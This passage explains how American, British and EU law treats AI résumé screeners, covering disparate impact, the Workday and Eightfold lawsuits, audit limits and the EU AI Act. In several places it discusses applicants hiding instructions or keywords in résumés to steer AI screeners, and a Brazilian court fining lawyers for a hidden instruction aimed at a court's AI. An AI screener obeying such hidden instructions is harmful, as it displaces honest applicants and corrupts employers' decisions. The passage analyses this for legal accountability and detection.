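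Serious lies on a CV can reach the English courts. In *R v Andrewes* (2022), a man had invented degrees and experience to become chief executive of a hospice. He did the job well for years, but the Supreme Court restored an order that he pay about £97,000 from his earnings. For most applicants who lie, dismissal is a more realistic risk. A British employee normally needs two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, though this is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

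The EU has no common rule on lying to get a job. In Germany, an employer can rescind an employment contract if the applicant's deliberate deception influenced the decision to hire. But German courts allow applicants to lie when an employer asks something it has no right to ask, such as whether they are pregnant. That exception wouldn't protect hidden text in a résumé, because the text doesn't answer a question.

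Applicants who use live answer assistants could also break recording laws, even if everything they say is true, because the software listens to the interviewer. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and Germany makes it a crime to secretly record private speech. It is unclear whether either law covers software that transcribes speech without keeping the audio.

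No reported decision in the US, UK or EU seems to settle whether hidden text in a job application is unlawful. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm's advice to employers, relies on a case in which a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to the court's AI in a petition. Lawyers owe courts special duties of honesty, so the fine is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a job applicant.

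An employer that wants to act on hidden text still needs proof of it. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* recommends stopping the affected process, preserving the evidence and logs, and working out what the AI recommended. The most important evidence is the original file, not the extracted text.

### When does a screener discriminate?

An employer can break American discrimination law without meaning to, by using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group and isn't justified by the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that people could do without them.

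A case under Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, has up to three stages. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity.

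The usual first check is the four-fifths comparison from federal guidelines of 1978:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a screener passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of their pass rates is 30/40 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, so the guidelines generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, though not proof. The ratio is also 0.75 if 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men pass, but one more woman passing would have closed that gap. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men, chance couldn't plausibly explain the difference.

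#### The federal government's retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, no longer brings disparate-impact cases. According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the EEOC's chair signed a plan on 4 June 2026 to drop disparate impact from investigations and never sue over it. Five days later, the Justice Department published an opinion calling the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In the department's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

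Reports differ on how far the opinion goes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes it as declaring disparate impact liability unconstitutional. The department's own announcement is narrower. It criticises the guidelines and sets out what a valid claim would need. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the law. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws.

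The four-fifths comparison may soon lose its official status. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Courts could still compare selection rates, but employers would lose a familiar federal standard for testing their own hiring.

### Can an employer defend a screener that rewards gaming?

An employer has to defend its screener under these rules only after somebody shows that it disadvantages a protected group. Hidden text is probably too rare to provide that evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about 1.4% of résumés were flagged in one experience group and 0.8% in another. If 30% of honest applicants and all flagged applicants passed, the two groups' pass rates would be 31.0% and 30.6%, an impact ratio of 0.99.

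AI rewriting is common enough to matter. Suppose 80% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones have an LLM rewrite their résumés, and a screener with self-preference passes 40% of the rewritten résumés and 20% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the effect is large:

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with a rewritten résumé | 80% × 40% = 32% | 30% × 40% = 12% |
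| Pass with their own writing | 20% × 20% = 4% | 70% × 20% = 14% |
| Total | 36% | 26% |

The ratio is 26/36 = 0.72, even if both groups are equally able to do the job. Age claims fall under a separate federal law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which lets an employer defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age. A preference for one writing style might be reasonable when hiring a copywriter but would be hard to justify when hiring a warehouse supervisor.

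Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the basic legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An employer can easily explain why it wants analysts who know forecasting, but it has more trouble explaining why it gives credit for a word that no recruiter can see or question.

Even so, a screener that rewards gaming could pass this test, because its scores may still predict performance quite well overall if only a few applicants game it. The Justice Department's standard would be even easier to meet, since an employer could call almost any screener useful for sorting thousands of applications.

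Applicants might do better at the third stage, by proposing an alternative. Removing hidden text before scoring would cost very little but would barely change the ratio between groups. Ignoring writing style could narrow a gap like the one in the table, and so could Cohen and colleagues' proposal to give every résumé the same AI rewrite.

#### Would a bias audit notice?

A standard bias audit compares groups, so it can miss gaming. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the screener shortlists 200 of each. If 40 of the men and 40 of the women on the shortlist got there by gaming the screener, both selection rates are still 20%, and the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. An auditor who receives only scores and demographic data can't identify those 80 applicants or the honest ones they displaced.

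An audit can also miss discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass audits while discriminating by race and role. Averaging across jobs is one way this could happen. If a screener passes 50% of one group and 25% of another for engineering jobs, and the reverse for sales jobs, both groups have a 37.5% pass rate overall when each sends equal numbers of applicants to the two jobs. An audit of the overall rates would show no disparity, even though one group's pass rate is half the other's for each job.

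To detect gaming, an auditor would have to compare the original files with the extracted text, score the résumés again without the hidden words, and count how many people move on or off the shortlist. An employer can request this, but bias-audit rules don't require it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case about AI screening is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features, and that all of them rejected him. Three other named applicants have joined him in alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. No court has decided whether any discrimination occurred.

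Discrimination law mainly covers employers, but Workday isn't the one hiring. The applicants argue that it acts as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed, finding that customers had allegedly delegated "traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants" to Workday's tools (quoted by Epstein Becker Green).

Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet only carries out the employer's rule (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). But Workday's tools allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others.

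The same distinction would probably matter in a dispute over applicants gaming a screener. The failure is the employer's if hidden keywords get past a filter the employer wrote, but the vendor bears more responsibility if its model follows a hidden instruction, at least when the result is unlawful discrimination.

#### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at that stage as a low bar. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the defendant typically asks the court to break up the group after the two sides have exchanged evidence, and the court then looks more closely. The group includes only people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and excludes anyone screened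 purely on criteria the employer chose.

Two rulings in 2026 widened the case. In one, on 6 March, Judge Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so an applicant's rights depend partly on where they sue.

The 22 June ruling concerned California law and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct under the state's discrimination law, even if its customers have not first been proven liable. Because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters, the law can also cover applicants outside the state. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as employment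 gaps, to screen people out, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications.

The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday keeps in separate accounts and can't freely access under its contracts. It also held that Workday's bias tests of one feature, Candidate Skills Match, are legally privileged because the company's lawyers chose the data and used the results to give advice. Strydom concludes that an employer can't count on the vendor's tests to defend its own decisions.

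On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the other claims class-action status. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data didn't include ages. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

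The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. The software could raise the rejection rate considerably without producing a new kind of outcome. The lack of evidence that the AI scored most of the group is a more serious problem for the applicants. If the AI features were off at about four in five of the employers they named, many applicants may have no claim over Workday's AI.

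The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the group action would become individual suits, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few people could afford to sue on their own over a job they might not have got anyway.

### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

In a second case, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying to get applicants access to their scores. In January 2026, they sued Eightfold, the vendor behind one of the LLM screening studies discussed earlier. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on that 1970 law and California's equivalents, so they don't have to prove discrimination.

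The Fair Credit Reporting Act was written with credit bureaus and background checks in mind, but it defines "consumer report" broadly. Fisher Phillips notes that the definition covers communications about a person's character as well as their credit. The applicants say Eightfold's assessments meet this definition because the company compiles information about people and sells employers a judgement of them. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which the software allegedly applies before any human reads the application.

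Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the allegation that Eightfold gets data from online sources, including social media profiles. Eightfold says it doesn't scrape social media. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that analyses information for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have ruled on that request yet.

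In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that the Act covered algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025, according to Built In. The applicants can still argue that the Act applies, but without the regulator's support.

If they win, ZwillGen says, an employer would probably have to tell an applicant about a damaging report before rejecting them, and the vendor would probably have to investigate disputed information and take reasonable steps towards accuracy. If a vendor's flag counted as part of the report, someone wrongly flagged for cheating could then see the flag and challenge it. A possible weakness in the case, according to ZwillGen, is that applicants arguably control a score based mostly on what they supplied.

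### Complaints about automated interviews

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC against HireVue and the software company Intuit. They acted for a deaf Indigenous Intuit employee who had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning in a recorded HireVue interview and Intuit refused. She didn't get the promotion, and she received feedback that she should practise active listening.

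HireVue replied that Intuit hadn't used its AI scoring for that interview. If this is correct, the complaint isn't evidence of a biased algorithm. Intuit could still have broken the law by refusing the captions, because employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants whether a person or software does the scoring. The complaint doesn't seem to have produced a public decision.

Massachusetts bans lie detectors in hiring. An applicant named Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS, claiming that a HireVue interview assessed his integrity from his face and voice and was therefore a lie detector. In 2024 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, but the parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector. Applicants could make the same argument against cheating detectors that infer dishonesty from eye movements or tone of voice.

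### What do American states and cities require?

State and local rules now matter more, because the EEOC has stopped enforcing disparate impact. Most of them cover discrimination and notice.

| Place | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent bias audit within the past year, published summary, notice to applicants | In force; enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois | No AI use that has a discriminatory effect; notice of AI use in hiring; consent before AI analyses a video interview | In force; the first two since January 2026, the video rule since 2020 |
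| California (discrimination) | Existing discrimination law applies to automated systems and to vendors acting as agents; records kept for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California (privacy) | Notice, access and, with exceptions, an opt-out when software largely replaces human decisions | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | "Reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI | Unsettled |
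| Connecticut | Employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | In force since October 2026 |

Legislators postponed the start of Colorado's law from February to the end of June 2026. In March, HR Dive still expected it to start in June, but a replacement was already under discussion, so the original duties may not apply.

New York's law covers fewer employers than its wording suggests. It applies only when software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The audits it requires compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and cites a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller criticised the law's enforcement. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, where the comptroller's staff found at least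 17 potential problems.

Illinois and California don't require an audit. Under California's rules, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can count as evidence for or against an employer. That gives employers a reason to test, but Bloomberg Government reports that the Justice Department's opinion has complicated the decision. An employer that finds a disparity may fear being sued if it does nothing and being accused of favouring one group if it changes the screener.

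### Britain and the EU

British equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which is much like disparate impact. A tribunal asks whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and whether the employer can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The law has no four-fifths threshold. Employers are also responsible for agents acting with their authority, and they can't escape a claim merely because a vendor's software produced the score.

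Data protection law gives applicants in Britain rights that most Americans lack. An employer that makes a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement must tell the applicant and let them comment, obtain human review and contest the result. A 2025 law introduced these safeguards and relaxed earlier limits on when employers could automate such decisions. The safeguards would apply to the applicants rejected in the ICO's example, where the hiring manager only glanced at those marked red.

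The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans significant decisions made solely by software unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or national law allows it. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened people's rights under the GDPR. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could cover a vendor's hiring score when recruiters nearly always follow it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how the software used their data, although a court or regulator may have to protect genuine trade secrets.

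#### The AI Act and manipulated inputs

The EU's AI Act is the only major law covered here that directly addresses manipulation of a screener. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The software's maker must design it to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its output, including with inputs designed to cause a mistake.

A hidden instruction seems to fit that description. Hidden keywords are less certain to fit, especially if they are true, because the model may process them exactly as intended. A visible lie almost certainly doesn't fit, since accepting it isn't a malfunction. The Act also requires resistance only at a level appropriate to the system, so one successful trick wouldn't prove a breach.

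The Act also requires employers to tell applicants that the system is in use, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

These duties don't apply to hiring systems yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and private employers' systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Since February 2025, though, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends this ban to job applicants.

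### Who answers to the honest applicant?

Suppose an employer interviews the top five applicants, and an honest applicant comes sixth because someone above her hid an instruction in a résumé. The other applicant deceived the employer, not her, so she has no fraud claim. She has no contract with the vendor to sue on. A private employer generally has no duty to hire or interview the best applicant, so carelessness about hidden text alone doesn't make it liable to her. She would need to connect the lost interview to a protected characteristic, such as her age or disability.

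Applicants for public jobs sometimes have more protection. The German constitution gives people equal access to public office according to ability, and a rejected applicant can ask a court to stop an appointment while it reviews the selection. British councils must appoint staff on merit. In these cases, a manipulated ranking could at least be a reason to challenge the decision.

An applicant who sued over losing an interview to someone who hid text in a résumé would have to prove that the text changed the ranking. She is unlikely even to learn about the text, because the other applicant's résumé is confidential. To prove its effect, she would need the original file, the screener's version and settings on that day, and a new ranking without the hidden text. Even then, she would have proved only that she lost an interview. If the five finalists had equal chances, she lost a 20% chance of the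 job, which may be worth less than the cost of the case.

An applicant wrongly flagged as a cheat has better options, because the error is in the data about him. In Britain and the EU, he can ask the employer for that data, which it must normally supply within a month, and demand that it correct anything inaccurate. A flag that records only a 60% probability of cheating is harder to get corrected than a statement that he cheated, since 60% may be exactly what the software calculated.

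In the US, his legal position depends heavily on why the detector flagged him. If it flagged him because of a stutter, the Americans with Disabilities Act may help, since it restricts selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability. He wouldn't need statistics about a group. If it flagged him only because he looks to one side when he thinks, he may have no claim unless the theory in the Eightfold case succeeds.

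Both applicants first have to find out that something went wrong. Claims Journal says there may be few lawsuits partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI. An American applicant also usually has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a federal discrimination complaint.

In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what basis. But it also held that a complete refusal to give any information can be one of the facts that lead a court to presume discrimination. If a court does presume it, the employer has to prove that there was none.
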